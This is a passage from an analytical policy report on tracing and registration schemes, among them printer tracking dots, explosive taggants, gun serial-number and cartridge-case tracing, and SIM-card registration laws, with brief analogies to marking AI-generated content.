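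Tests have found tracking dots on many colour printers, but not all. Researchers in Dresden examined 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers and released software that masks the dots, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). They found dots on most of the printers, as Help Net Security's *Researchers release app that masks printers’ tracking dots* reported. EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* records none on the 14 Oki and four Samsung models tested, on most of Xerox's Phaser series or on several older Hewlett-Packard machines, but it records them on every DocuColor listed.

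These printers may still have a code that nobody has found. EFF stopped updating the list and now advises people to assume that all recent colour laser printers mark their pages somehow, whether or not they use yellow dots. It knows of no deliberate serial numbers in the output of other kinds of printer, including inkjets. That leaves a large gap for counterfeiters. The central banks anticipated this in 1995, when they considered scanners linked to personal computers a potentially greater threat than colour copiers.

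When a page has dots, they usually survive ordinary handling, because the pattern repeats and a fragment of the page can be enough to recover it. Reading them with software is less reliable. Van Beusekom and colleagues tested a program on 67 scanned test pages. It only had to recognise the spacing of the pattern, which narrows down the type of printer. It got the vertical spacing right on 91% of pages and both spacings right on 85%. Some errors came from worn printers that scattered toner, and others from machines that put dots only near printed areas. A trained examiner with a microscope might do better, but the test pages were cleaner than much of what police receive.

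### Reality Winner and the six people who printed the report

In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), mailed a top-secret report on Russian election hacking to the news site The Intercept. The Intercept gave the agency a copy to check and then published the report with its yellow dots intact. Researchers soon decoded the dots and found that the page had been printed at 6:20 a.m. on 9 May 2017, by the printer's clock, on a printer with serial number 29535218. Because the FBI had arrested Winner before the story appeared, many people concluded that the dots had given her away.

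The FBI's sworn account gives a different explanation of how Winner was identified, and it does not mention the dots. In *Criminal Complaint*, Garrick (2017), the agent on the case, wrote that creases in the pages suggested someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. The agency's records showed that six people had printed it. The agency then examined all six desk computers, and only Winner's showed email contact with the news outlet. When Garrick questioned her at home on 3 June, she admitted printing the report and sending it by post.

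The emails were weak evidence by themselves. According to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*, a separate search warrant affidavit shows that Winner had asked for a podcast transcript and received a confirmation. But a reporter had also sent a picture of the report to a second contractor and mentioned that it had arrived postmarked Augusta, Georgia, where Winner lived, and that contractor told the agency.

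The dots could have identified the printer and the minute of printing, but not the person. If the agency's records showed who sent each job to which printer, investigators could have matched the dots to one of the six print jobs. That might have been decisive if none of the six people had contacted The Intercept, or if six hundred people had printed the report. The affidavit dates Winner's printing to about 9 May, the date encoded in the dots. The agency's records would also have supplied that date, so the match isn't evidence that anyone decoded the dots.

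Investigators may still have used the dots and left them out of the affidavit to keep the method secret. Garrick states that the affidavit omits some of what he knew, and Anzuoni reports that security experts thought the dots at least corroborated the other evidence. Even so, the evidence in the affidavit was enough to lead to Winner without the dots, and the most important part of it was an ordinary log of who had printed what.

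### Pamphlets and banknotes

The privacy objection is that the dots mark every page to trace a tiny number of counterfeits. EFF pointed out that the government could use them to find whoever bought the printer behind an anonymous political pamphlet, without going to court or notifying that person. Communist Romania had to collect type samples from typewriter owners to get a similar power, a step that colour printers make unnecessary because every page already carries the identifying dots. In The Register's *Secret printer ID codes may breach EU privacy laws* (2008), Danny O'Brien of EFF gave the example of China, where tracing a critical leaflet only as far as a suburb or print shop could be dangerous for its author.

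Speaking for Xerox, Crean told EFF that the company considered each Secret Service request individually and identified machines only in cases of suspected counterfeit currency. That may have been true, but it was company policy, and no law required Xerox to follow it or other manufacturers to adopt it.

A 1971 case shows that the worry about political use was reasonable. Activists broke into an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent newspapers copies of files that exposed the bureau's campaign against left-wing groups. Anzuoni recounts that Xerox helped the FBI identify the copier model and handed over a list of customers who leased it, then refused to cooperate further. The FBI never prosecuted anyone for the break-in. If each page had carried a serial number, the FBI could have started from a single machine. There is no well-known case of police using the dots in this way, but the scheme is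 secret and has no published records, so such a case would be unlikely to become public.

The uses of tracking dots did widen beyond banknotes. By 2007, Europol was handling more printer-code requests about documents than about forged euros, according to *Tracking dots in printers*. This is scope growth, the use of a tracing system for purposes beyond those given when it was introduced. It is less serious if the documents were mostly forged identity papers, which seems likely given Europol's work. Europol's instructors also helped train Russian police in the system, and the JBMA's draft rules would not have stopped a police force from tracing leaflets.

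The dots address a real problem, since colour copiers let people with no printing skills make passable counterfeits, and a serial number reveals nothing about a law-abiding owner unless somebody looks it up. But for banknotes, the central banks were developing a narrower remedy at the same time. A copier that recognises a banknote and refuses to copy it interferes only with the counterfeiter and leaves other people's pages unmarked. Tracing still helps when recognition fails, or when the forged item is something like a train ticket or an identity card, which there is no reason to block copiers from copying. The best case for the dots therefore rests on uses that nobody mentioned when justifying them, and without a count of successful traces it is hard to say whether those uses are worth marking every page.

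European data protection law offered only partial help. Frattini accepted that tracing might violate the right to privacy, but only to the extent that it identified individuals, and said the printed information didn't necessarily do so. That is true of a serial number alone, but by 2003 Europol had already persuaded EU governments to fund a database to hold decoded printer information alongside personal data on the companies and people connected to it.

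## Marking physical evidence: explosives, guns and cartridge cases

For explosives and guns, unlike printer dots, police and evaluators counted the results, and their figures show where such traces usually end.

### Coded particles in explosives

An identification taggant is a coded particle that a manufacturer mixes into an explosive so that investigators can recover it from the debris and read its code. The most thoroughly tested kind, developed by the American company 3M, resembles a tiny chip of paint. The order of its coloured layers is the code. One layer responds to a magnet and another glows under ultraviolet light, which makes the chips easier to find. The chips tend to crack across the layers in a blast, so a fragment can still show the whole sequence.

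American manufacturers produced more than 6 million pounds of tagged explosives in a trial in the late 1970s, and Congress considered making the tags, called taggants, compulsory. *Taggants in Explosives* (1980), a report by Congress's advisory Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), examined the proposal. The taggants would carry a code identifying the batch, and investigators would use sales records to list its last legal buyers. The list would usually be short, but could include as many as a hundred names. OTA expected this to help with almost all significant bombings that used commercial explosives. It estimated the cost at about $25 million a year, or several times that if the law also covered blasting agents, the cheap ammonium nitrate mixtures that make up most commercial explosives.

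The sharpest dispute was over whether bombers would evade tagging. Explosives experts told OTA that bombers could steal untagged explosives, remove the taggants or make their own explosives. Police and terrorism experts agreed that this was possible but thought few bombers would go to the trouble. OTA agreed with the police about most bombers but doubted that taggants would do much against the most sophisticated terrorists and professional criminals. It roughly estimated that vandals, experimenters and mentally disturbed people carried out about three-quarters of American bombings, and terrorists 12%. As the explosives industry pointed out, taggants might therefore have worked against most bombers but failed against the most dangerous ones. Congress did not adopt the proposal, and it stopped funding the research.

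Switzerland went ahead with taggants in explosives, issuing its regulations in March 1980, a month before OTA reported, so OTA had no Swiss results to consider. A committee of the National Research Council (NRC), which advises the US government on science, visited in 1997 and described the system in *Summary of European Site Visit* (1998). After a large bombing, specialists from a national laboratory vacuum the centre of the crater, sieve the debris and pull out the magnetic fragments. They float these in a salt solution to separate out the taggants, then read the taggants' colours under a microscope.

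At first, Swiss law required a different code for each type of explosive. Manufacturers couldn't keep up and often ended up with two codes in one product, so after two years the authorities settled for one code per manufacturer, changed about every six months. Retailers kept buyers' names but didn't record which batch each buyer received. Police could therefore use a taggant to learn who made an explosive and roughly when, but not which of the possible buyers had bought it. They found taggants most useful for recognising stolen explosives and connecting bombings by the same person.

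The Swiss counted 254 bomb attacks from 1984 to 1994, and the laboratory found taggants after 63 of them. Police solved 44% of those 63 cases and 16% of the other 191, which looks like strong evidence for tagging.

The comparison probably overstates the taggants' benefit, because the two groups involved different kinds of crime. According to the NRC's summary, police solved 23 attacks with improvised bombs and 31 of 71 safe-breakings. The summary describes these as tagged cases, but they add up to 54, its total for all solved cases. If that total is right, police solved about 44% of safe-breakings and 12% of the other attacks. Safe-breakers are likely to use commercial explosives, which contain taggants, while people who blow up mailboxes mostly use fireworks or gunpowder, which don't. Much of the apparent benefit may be due to safe-breakers being easier to catch. The figures also contain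 an error, since the solved cases with and without taggants add up to 59, not 54.

The Swiss record doesn't give a survival rate either. When the laboratory found fewer than ten particles, it concluded that the bomb had contained an untagged explosive, so any tagged bomb whose particles disappeared was counted as untagged. Between 1989 and 1994 the Swiss recorded dynamite 31 times, but only ten entries were for tagged dynamite, although the law was already nine years old in 1989. The other 21 might have been old or foreign stock, or tagged dynamite whose taggants weren't found. The laboratory's staff considered the concentration of particles barely high enough for reliable recovery.

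High-profile bombings in Switzerland fell to zero after the regulations took effect. But the same regulations also required buyers to have licences and explosives to be kept in locked storage, and they cut the number of explosives retailers from at least 200 to fewer than 50. Terrorism in the region was also declining for political reasons.

The United States, by contrast, kept better sales records but printed date codes on the packaging of explosives, where a blast would destroy them. This was enough to trace explosives that police found before they went off. In 1995 the records and codes helped federal agents complete 240 traces of recovered, stolen or abandoned explosives, according to the National Research Council's *Taggants for Preblast and Postblast Identification of Explosives* (1998).

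The committee advised against compulsory tagging at the existing level of threat. Taggants would have added 6–11% to the price of premium dynamite and 60–109% to that of the most common blasting agent. Tagged explosives from quarries might also leave particles in building materials such as wallboard, so investigators at a bombed building could recover a code unrelated to the bomb and attribute the explosive falsely. The committee knew of no evidence that taggants deter bombers. It recommended tagging only packaged high explosives if bombings with them became more common, because they were a small part of the market and bombers needed them to set off the cheaper mixtures.

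Homemade explosives were the larger gap. British officials told the committee that they had made commercial explosives so hard to buy or steal that the Irish Republican Army had turned to making its own from fertiliser. The officials saw this as a success, but it was also the kind of displacement that the explosives experts had predicted to OTA. Investigators already knew who was behind those bombings, and sympathetic farmers could supply the fertiliser, so a taggant would have added little.

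Interest in tagging revived anyway. Swissinfo's *Swiss explosives tracing attracts EU interest* reported that Frattini, the EU's justice commissioner, wanted taggants at the top of the agenda for a terrorism conference. A week earlier, British police had announced that they had foiled a plot to blow up airliners with homemade liquid explosives disguised as drinks, which tags in factory-made explosives would not have helped trace.

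### From a serial number to the first buyer

A gun's serial number is much easier to read than a taggant, and American law requires more records linked to it. When police recover a gun, they can send its details to the National Tracing Center, run by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The centre asks the manufacturer or importer where the gun went, then traces it through any wholesaler to the shop that sold it. The shop's records name the buyer. ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* describes this person as the last known retail purchaser, and tracing normally goes no further.

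Dealers keep most of the records. The centre can search some dealers' electronic sales records remotely, but ATF says that it can do so only by serial number and that the data remain with the dealer. An official can therefore use that system to find a gun's buyer, but not to look up a person's guns. The centre also accepts requests only for criminal investigations. These limits are tighter than any in the central banks' draft rules on reading printer dots.

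A dealer that closes must send its records to ATF within 30 days. These records helped complete 46% of the trace requests the centre received in 2022 and 2023, according to ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*. In 2026 ATF proposed new retention periods. Everytown, which campaigns for gun control, objects in its *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026) that the proposal would let dealers destroy millions of important records and force ATF to do the same. A serial number can remain on a gun after the records needed to trace it are gone, just as a mark can remain in AI-generated content after the provider's log is gone.

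The centre processed nearly 640,000 requests in the 2024 fiscal year. It usually finds a buyer. Of the 515,121 guns that American police recovered in 2023 and submitted for tracing, ATF traced 79.8% to a purchaser. The buyer is much less often the person police are looking for. For every 1,000 guns recovered and submitted in 2022 and 2023, the outcomes were roughly these:

| Outcome | Guns |
|---|---|
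| No buyer identified | 204 |
| Buyer identified, and police found the gun with that buyer | 102 |
| Buyer identified, but police found the gun with someone else | 444 |
| Buyer identified, but police didn't know who had the gun | 250 |

About four in five traces succeeded by ATF's measure, but only one in ten identified the person who had the gun. That share would be about 15% if the guns with no known possessor followed the same pattern as the others. Where police caught someone holding the gun, they had a suspect before they requested a trace.

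The gap arises because guns change hands after their first sale. Federal law doesn't generally require private owners to record a sale, so the next owner may not appear in any register. Some first buyers act for people who couldn't pass a background check, and others have their guns stolen. Owners and dealers reported more than a million guns stolen between 2017 and 2021, over 95% of them from private citizens.

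A trace to the first buyer can still help investigators find whoever supplies guns to criminals. A buyer whose guns keep turning up at crime scenes is worth investigating even if that person never fired one. ATF treats a gap of less than three years between sale and recovery as a possible sign of trafficking, and in 2023 about half of the guns it traced to a buyer fell within that period. Roughly one in ten came from a sale of several guns at once.

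The number of cases this solves is harder to estimate. ATF's percentages measure completed traces, and ATF (2026) acknowledges that not all requests produce usable leads. Police also choose which guns to submit, so the totals don't describe all guns used in crime. Some traces presumably fail because the gun's serial number is damaged or missing. Filing off the number stops a trace at its first step unless a laboratory can restore the digits.

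### Guns that never had a number

People who build guns at home, by assembling a kit or 3D-printing the main parts, can avoid the serial number, much as someone who runs an openly downloadable AI model can avoid a company's marks. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis* counts 1,629 suspected homemade guns that police recovered and reported in 2017, and 27,490 in 2023. The 2023 figure is equivalent to about 5% of all the guns that police submitted for tracing that year. The vast majority of the suspected homemade guns had no number that led to a buyer.

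Some of the increase came from ATF teaching police to identify and report these weapons. The count also includes devices that convert ordinary pistols into machine guns. But ATF thinks police recovered many homemade guns without reporting them, so the true number is probably higher.

A federal rule that took effect in August 2022 extended the marking system to many of these products by making clear that certain kits count as firearms. Sellers must therefore put serial numbers on those kits, keep records and check buyers' backgrounds. In March 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, finding that at least some kits fall within the Gun Control Act of 1968. The ruling removed the easiest way for people who buy from law-abiding sellers to get an untraceable gun.

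Reported recoveries rose by 41% from 2021 to 2022 and by only 1% from 2022 to 2023. The timing is consistent with the rule having an effect, but this is only a before-and-after comparison covering the rule's first 16 months. Printed guns are a harder problem because there may be no kit seller to regulate. ATF reports that police are encountering them more often. In one Wisconsin investigation, agents found several printers and gun design files in a suspect's basement.

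### Recording every new gun

A gun also marks its cartridge cases, the metal shells that hold the powder and bullet. The firing pin and the metal behind the cartridge leave microscopic impressions on the case. A semi-automatic pistol then ejects the case, and the shooter often leaves it behind. Maryland and New York tried to use these impressions to trace guns. Under a law passed in 2000, Maryland required a test-fired case from every new handgun sold. Police could match a case from a crime scene to one in the collection and look up the gun's buyer. New York began a similar programme in 2001.

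Neither database produced many useful matches. New York abandoned its programme in 2012, and Maryland repealed its requirement in 2015.

Their design made poor results likely. Suppose comparison software wrongly flags one gun in a thousand as a possible match. In a database of 100,000 guns, every search would produce about 100 false candidates and at most one correct one. Each new sale adds to the false candidates, although hardly any buyers will ever shoot someone. The database also can't contain older guns or guns from elsewhere. Nationally, 28% of traced crime guns turn up outside the state where a dealer sold them.

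Even a correct match would have led only to the first buyer, which is little help with a shooting because the gun has usually changed hands by the time police recover it. ATF's *National Integrated Ballistic Information Network (NIBIN) Updates and New Analysis* covers recovered pistols for which police knew both the buyer and the possessor. The two were different people for 91% of the pistols fired in a shooting, compared with 81% of those with no link to one.

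California tried to avoid image comparison with a microstamping law, signed in 2007, that required new models of semi-automatic pistol to stamp a code onto each cartridge case as they fired. An examiner could read the pistol's make, model and serial number from the case, without having the gun or searching thousands of similar images. The state put the requirement into effect in 2013, after certifying that no patent restricted the technology.

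Manufacturers submitted no new models that met the requirement. They argued that the technology was unreliable and that a criminal could file down or replace the firing pin. The law let them keep selling models that California had already approved, so they could refuse to comply without leaving the market. As a result, buyers were left with older designs and police got no stamped cartridge cases. A federal judge blocked the requirement in 2023, and the legislature passed a replacement that year, set to start in 2028.

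The microstamping scheme failed because it did not cover guns already on the market, so it is still unknown whether microstamping would have survived use by criminals. The EU's AI Act does not have this gap, because its marking duty also covers AI systems that were already on the market.

### Recording evidence from crimes

ATF's cartridge database, NIBIN, uses the same impressions but collects them differently. Police enter images of cartridge cases found at shootings and of cases test-fired from guns they have recovered. Software looks for similar images, and trained staff review the results. A likely match connects two shootings, or a shooting and a gun, even if nobody knows who bought the gun.

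A murder in Racine, Wisconsin, shows how this works. In August 2021 police found a woman shot dead in her locked apartment, with eight cartridge cases around her. A NIBIN search found no match. Three weeks later, officers answering a disturbance call arrested a man who was carrying a pistol illegally. A test-fired case from the pistol matched those in the apartment. Investigators then found video of the man leaving the building and phone records that placed him there, and a jury convicted him. Police already knew the man's name from the arrest, so they needed the match only to connect his pistol to the murder.

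In Washington, D.C., NIBIN linked one pistol to nine shootings over about six months. Investigators compared the evidence from all nine and identified the gunman. The pistol's serial number led to someone else, who had bought it in Virginia.

Such a database is productive because some guns are used in more than one shooting. ATF examined 113,359 pistols that police had recovered between 2019 and 2023 and linked to at least one shooting. A third of them had been used in two or more shootings, and those pistols accounted for 61% of the shootings in the sample. A cartridge case from one shooting therefore has a reasonable chance of matching a case from another, while a case from a newly sold handgun has very little chance of matching anything.

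*Foreword by ATF Director Dettelbach* reports that by December 2023 NIBIN held about 6.5 million pieces of evidence and had generated about 1,060,000 leads, or roughly one for every six items. A lead means only that the same gun probably fired two cartridges, and the total doesn't show how many leads ended in a conviction or how many of those cases police would have solved anyway. Racine and Washington are also cases that ATF chose to publicise. NIBIN still has a much better record than the state databases, which produced hardly any matches.

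Serial numbers help investigators find a gun's sellers and buyers, because dealers must record each sale. The cartridge cases in NIBIN are more useful for connecting crimes, because the database contains little except evidence from crimes and guns that police have seized. Swiss taggants were also more useful for linking bombings than for finding whoever bought the explosive. Maryland and New York tried to identify shooters from records of lawful first sales, but shooters had usually obtained their guns later and from someone else.

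NIBIN cannot help investigate a gun's first known shooting until police recover the gun or someone fires it again. In Racine that took three weeks, and might never have happened if the killer had thrown the pistol away. A complete register could in principle help immediately, which is the best argument for recording everything. An AI company that kept detailed records only of outputs people had reported would accept a similar limitation in return for holding far less information about its other users.

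## Registering the buyer: identity checks for SIM cards

A SIM card is the small chip that identifies a subscriber to a mobile network. In many countries, people used to be able to buy prepaid cards, which need no contract, for cash and without giving a name. Most governments, about 160, have since made registration compulsory, according to *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*, a policy statement by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. South Korea once imposed a similar check on people who posted online comments, and some AI companies now check their users' identities.

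A SIM register lists the first buyer, as American gun dealers' sales records do, but it can be much more complete. A new law can cover even cards sold years earlier, because a phone company can disconnect any number whose owner fails to register, while a gun maker can't recall the guns it has already sold.

### From a number to a name

The buyer shows an identity document, the seller records the details against the new phone number, and the phone company activates the card. Countries differ mainly in whether anyone checks the document, as GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) explains. In many countries the seller only looks at it. Elsewhere the company can compare the details with a national identity register to confirm that the name and identity number match. In Pakistan the buyer also gives a fingerprint, which the company compares with the one the government holds.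 Nigeria collected biometric data, such as fingerprints and photographs, but did not link it to government identity records. Unlinked fingerprints can show that the same person registered two cards, but not who that person is.

Suppose a fraudster phones a pensioner and police ask the phone company who registered the number. The company can give them only what it recorded, usually a name and a document number, and sometimes an address or photograph. Police may also be able to list every number registered in one person's name. Neither search shows who was using the phone. GSMA notes that the head of a household often activates SIM cards for the whole family, so a card may be registered to the wrong relative even when nobody gave false details.

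Police can often identify the user of an anonymous SIM card from the phone company's records, which show the numbers it called and roughly where it was. Registration gives them a name at the start, which is valuable if it is the name of the person using the card.

### Mexico's three registers

Criminals in Mexico phone people to extort money, sometimes by pretending to have kidnapped a relative. The government has tried three times to deal with this by registering phone users.

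Mexico introduced its first SIM register in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after an official assessment concluded that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes concerned. GSMA's *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013) lists the Senate's reasons for the repeal. Between 2009 and 2010, the number of extortion calls recorded daily rose by 40% and kidnappings by 8%. Phone companies had thousands of agents, who couldn't always check what customers told them, and customers had no reason to keep their details up to date. The Senate also thought the register might encourage phone theft and false registration, and lead to accusations against people whose identities had been stolen.

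The crime figures are weak evidence that the register failed. They compare two years in a single country, and the register was incomplete for much of that period because the deadline for registering was not until April 2010. The digital-rights group R3D also broadened the 40% claim in a briefing for the Senate on the second register. It wrote that the crime of extortion rose by 40% while the first register operated, although the original figure counted calls over one year.

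The register's design better explains its failure. People sent in their details by text message, and nothing guaranteed that those details were true, as the legal scholar Dante Haro Reyes pointed out at the time in the University of Guadalajara bulletin *Difícil frenar la delincuencia con el registro de celulares*. An extortionist could therefore meet the registration requirement with a stranger's name.

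R3D gives a different reason for the repeal, writing in Vocero that the government scrapped the register because the database had leaked and was for sale on the black market. GSMA's list of the Senate's reasons includes improper access only as a risk. Both accounts could be true, but the leak doesn't seem to have been the official reason.

In April 2021 Mexico adopted a more intrusive law. Users would have to provide their name, nationality, identity number, proof of address and biometric data, according to R3D's *Acción de Inconstitucionalidad 82/2021 y su acumulada 86/2021*, a brief the group and its allies submitted to the Supreme Court. Anyone who refused could lose their line permanently. Police and prosecutors could consult the register without asking a judge first.

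The Supreme Court struck down the whole law in April 2022. It explained in a press release that other measures could protect public safety equally well with less damage to privacy (SCJN, 2022). The court did not find that registration is useless, although the senators and the data protection institute that brought the case had argued that nobody had shown such a database to be useful against crime. The judges tested the law against the right to privacy and declined to assess its political wisdom.

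The full judgment, the SCJN's *Acción de Inconstitucionalidad 82/2021 y acumulada*, treats collecting and keeping personal data as one intrusion and letting somebody use it as another, and requires a separate justification for each. On this reasoning, a government can't defend a register of the whole population merely by pointing to strict rules on who may search it.

Mexico's current rule dates from 9 December 2025, when the telecoms regulator, the CRT, published guidelines for linking every mobile line to its holder. The official summary in the SCJN's *Síntesis del Diario Oficial de la Federación* (2025) adds "and where applicable, users", which allows for the holder and the user being different people. This time the phone companies hold the data instead of the government, according to El Cronista's *Evita que el gobierno bloquee tu línea telefónica*. That avoids a central state database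 like the one planned in 2021, but it doesn't determine how easily police can get the records.

In June 2026, with 63 million lines linked, the regulator extended registration to December, as Tribuna's *CRT extiende el registro de líneas celulares con CURP en México* (2026) reported. By 5 December the total was 107.8 million lines, or 89.9% of the target, according to unomasuno's *Más de 2 millones de líneas celulares terminadas en 7* (2026). Coverage is high, but the total includes any lines linked to the wrong person. The regulator was already warning people who found unfamiliar numbers under their CURP, the national population code, to cancel them at once or risk fraud and legal trouble, according to El Imparcial's *¿Detectaste números desconocidos en tu CURP?* (2026). Letting people check which lines are in their name is a simple safeguard that any register could copy, but it leaves victims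 to correct false links themselves.

### Does registration reduce crime?

GSMA maintains that no empirical evidence shows that compulsory registration directly reduces crime, but police in the Philippines disagree. The Inquirer's *PNP* reports that the country's police chief argued the benefits of registration would outweigh the privacy concerns, at a time when the country had about 120 million mobile users, 95% of them on prepaid cards. When President Marcos signed the law, he said it would help police solve crimes and deter people from committing them, according to Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*. The police later reported 42.9% less cybercrime after the law took full effect, according to the Manila Bulletin's *SIM card registration works*.

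Registration may well have contributed to this large fall, but other things may have changed at the same time, such as how many victims went to the police or whether fraudsters moved from text messages to internet apps. The figure also doesn't show how many suspects police identified through the register. If registration caused the fall, it may have worked mainly by deterrence, as data retention seems to have done in Europe.

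Police elsewhere have a reasonable complaint about anonymous cards. In a 2003 parliamentary debate, the Swiss politician Doris Leuthard said that 60–70% of phone interceptions involved prepaid phones, and 90–100% in organised crime cases. GSMA's 2013 paper repeats these figures in a footnote. They measure how often police encountered prepaid phones, not how often a register would have named the user. Organised criminals are also best able to get a card in somebody else's name.

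Two official reviews examined whether registration helps investigators. After the London bombings of July 2005, a British group of police, intelligence and phone company experts concluded that compulsory registration "would not deliver any significant new benefits to the investigatory process" and thought it would undermine voluntary registration. Their report is confidential, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. In 2012 the European Commission asked EU governments for evidence of benefits and found none that showed a need for common European rules, though it did not conclude that registration doesn't work.

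GSMA is not neutral on SIM registration. Its members pay for registration and lose customers when people can't or won't register, and in its policy statement GSMA asks governments to contribute to the cost. But operators can also benefit from knowing who their customers are, and GSMA promotes registered phone numbers as a way to sign people up for mobile money and other services. Its main interest is therefore in avoiding expensive or badly designed rules, and it has some reason to support a cheap register that works.

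GSMA's statement has been repeated so widely that it can look like several independent findings. R3D and the civil liberties group Statewatch both cite GSMA. Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration* goes beyond saying that evidence is lacking and calls the existing evidence "clear" that registration has no direct effect on crime, which nobody has shown either. GSMA's 2013 paper in turn cites Jentzsch (2012), *Implications of Mandatory Registration of Mobile Phone Users in Africa*. Its statistical model covers 32 countries from 2000 to 2010 and measures phone take-up, which grew more slowly after countries introduced registration. This is good evidence of a drawback, but the model doesn't measure the effect on crime.

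Krishnakumar's law review article *Missed Connections?*, which has no obvious commercial interest behind it, reaches much the same conclusion as GSMA. By the end of 2018, at least 150 jurisdictions had banned unregistered prepaid SIM cards. Nearly all cited security or law enforcement, but none had offered more than largely anecdotal evidence of a benefit. The United States, Britain and Israel, all frequent targets of terrorism, had no such rule. Neither GSMA nor Krishnakumar found a study that properly compared crime in countries with and without registration.

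Such a study should be possible because governments introduced their rules at different times, the kind of variation Maennig and Wilhelm used to estimate the effect of data retention. Mexico offers a better test because it set registration deadlines by the last digit of the phone number. Numbers ending in 0 had to be registered by 15 August 2026, while those ending in 9 have until 31 December. Since the last digit is unrelated to the owner's honesty, a researcher could compare complaints about the two groups during the autumn. A fall confined to numbers ending in 0 would show that the deadline had some effect, though perhaps only because extortionists had switched to numbers with a later deadline. Comparing total complaints with earlier months would help show whether extortion had fallen overall.

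### Borrowed names and ready-registered cards

The best measurement of how often SIM registers name the wrong person comes from a survey of ordinary users in seven low- and middle-income countries, where 18% of SIM cards were in another person's name (cited in Luhanga, Sowon and colleagues, 2023, *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration*). Most people using these cards had no identity document of their own. The rate among criminals is presumably higher.

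Luhanga and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Kenya and Tanzania in 2022 about how SIM cards come to be registered in someone else's name. Most had used a relative's or friend's identity document, usually with permission but sometimes without. Phone company agents also sold cards they had already registered to earlier customers without telling them. The interviews can't show how common each practice is. The difference matters to police, though. If a woman registered a card for her cousin, the wrong person is in the register, but she can tell police who has the phone. If an agent used her details without her knowledge, the trace ends with someone who knows nothing about the card and may have trouble proving it. The researchers list wrongful arrest among the risks.

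Tanzania's stricter checks solve only part of this problem. The country announced registration in 2009, and since 2020 sellers have been allowed to accept only the national identity card. They take the buyer's fingerprints and compare them with the national database. A person can normally register one SIM card per network for calls, messages and data. The fingerprint check makes it much harder to register a SIM card with a stolen document, because the document's owner has to be there. But it can't stop the owner from giving the SIM card to somebody else afterwards, or keep the register accurate over time. ENACT (2020), a research programme on organised crime in Africa, criticised Tanzania's law for not requiring companies to remove people from the register promptly when they die, which leaves their details available to criminals.

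Limits on the number of cards per person have a similar weakness. Mexico and Kenya set the limit at ten. When South African networks moved towards the same limit, a security specialist told Daily Maverick (2016) that a street vendor with 100 registered cards would get ten friends to register ten each, or make up ten identities. Checking documents against a national register would stop the vendor from making up identities, but not from using friends. A limit still raises the price of a falsely registered card, and may deter a fraudster who needs hundreds.

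Criminals can also avoid a national register by using a card from a country that doesn't require registration, since foreign cards work on local networks through roaming. GSMA's 2013 paper mentions this route and reports that some Australian criminals bought phone shops to secure their own supply of untraceable cards. How often criminals do either is unclear. A single country would struggle to stop the use of foreign cards, because blocking them would also cut off tourists and business travellers.

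### Leaks, lost lines and people without documents

A complete register is also valuable to thieves. On 31 August 2022, a hacker using the name Bjorka advertised 1.3 billion Indonesian SIM registrations on a forum for stolen data. According to Privacy International, the leak exposed national identity numbers along with names and phone numbers. There were several times more registrations than people in Indonesia, so the data presumably included many cards that had long been discarded. Keeping old registrations may occasionally help an investigation, but it also makes any leak larger.

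Collecting biometric data is riskier than collecting phone numbers, because people cannchange their fingerprints. GSMA's 2016 report describes a partial remedy. A company that can check a fingerprint against a government register needs to keep only proof that the check succeeded, not a copy of the fingerprint. An AI company that verifies its users could do the same. The government's database would still be a target, but the country would have one collection of fingerprints to protect instead of one per phone company.

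The harm from disconnection is more certain, because governments enforce registration by cutting off unregistered lines. Rwanda disconnected more than 485,000 cards after extending its deadline several times. After a Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan ordered over 100 million people to give fingerprints or lose phone service, according to The Express Tribune. El Financiero's *¿'Rebelión’ en el registro de líneas móviles?* (2026) reported that Mexico's first round of suspensions affected about 2.5 million users. The regulator expected to restore about 2.6 million lines within days. Customers complained of faults in the phone companies' registration systems, so some of those suspended had probably tried to register.

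Suspended lines in Mexico can still make emergency calls, according to ejecentral's *CRT niega prórroga para registrar celulares* (2026). Without this exception, a rule meant to fight crime can leave people unable to call the police. Losing a line may also cut people off from their money, because across much of Africa a phone number is also the number of a mobile money account. Replacing a lost card can require the document, and sometimes the fingerprint, of the person who registered it, so somebody whose card is registered in a friend's name may need that friend's help to reach their own savings. Earlier research cited by Luhanga and colleagues found that poor people in Tanzanian cities lost the contacts saved on disconnected cards, and missed offers of casual work as a result.

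These burdens fall mostly on people without identity documents. About 850 million people worldwide lack an official identity document, half of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Women are more likely than men to lack one, according to Privacy International's *Africa*. Some people without documents live far from a registration office or can't afford the fees, and others don't have the birth certificate they need to apply.

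In Tanzania, requiring a national ID for SIM cards may have pushed the state to document more people. Before the requirement took effect in 2020, only 24% of the population had a national ID, partly because few people wanted one. By December 2022, about 72% of adults had registered for one, but the authorities had produced cards for fewer than half of them.

Excluding people also makes the register less accurate. According to research that Luhanga and colleagues review, disconnections have increased the use of cards in other people's names, especially among people without documents. When a government enforces registration before everyone can get an identity document, a larger share of lines have a name attached, but more of those names are wrong, so police could trust each one less.

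Interviewees in Kenya and Tanzania knew these problems well, but many still supported registration because they wanted something done about mobile money fraud. Their support deserves weight because they are the people fraudsters call, but it doesn't settle how much data a register should hold or who may see it. The United Arab Emirates takes buyers' fingerprints and keeps users' data for two years, even after a card stops working, according to Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens?*. Nigeria and Pakistan also require biometric data, but police there need a warrant to see a user's records.

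## Registering the writer: presses, typewriters and South Korea's real-name rule

SIM registers attach a name to a phone number before anyone makes a call. Governments tried something similar much earlier by registering presses and typewriters. South Korea later applied the idea to writers, requiring anyone who commented on a large website to prove their identity first. Researchers studied what people wrote before and after the Korean rule, which provides some evidence of how identification affects both lawful speech and abuse.

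### Presses and typewriters

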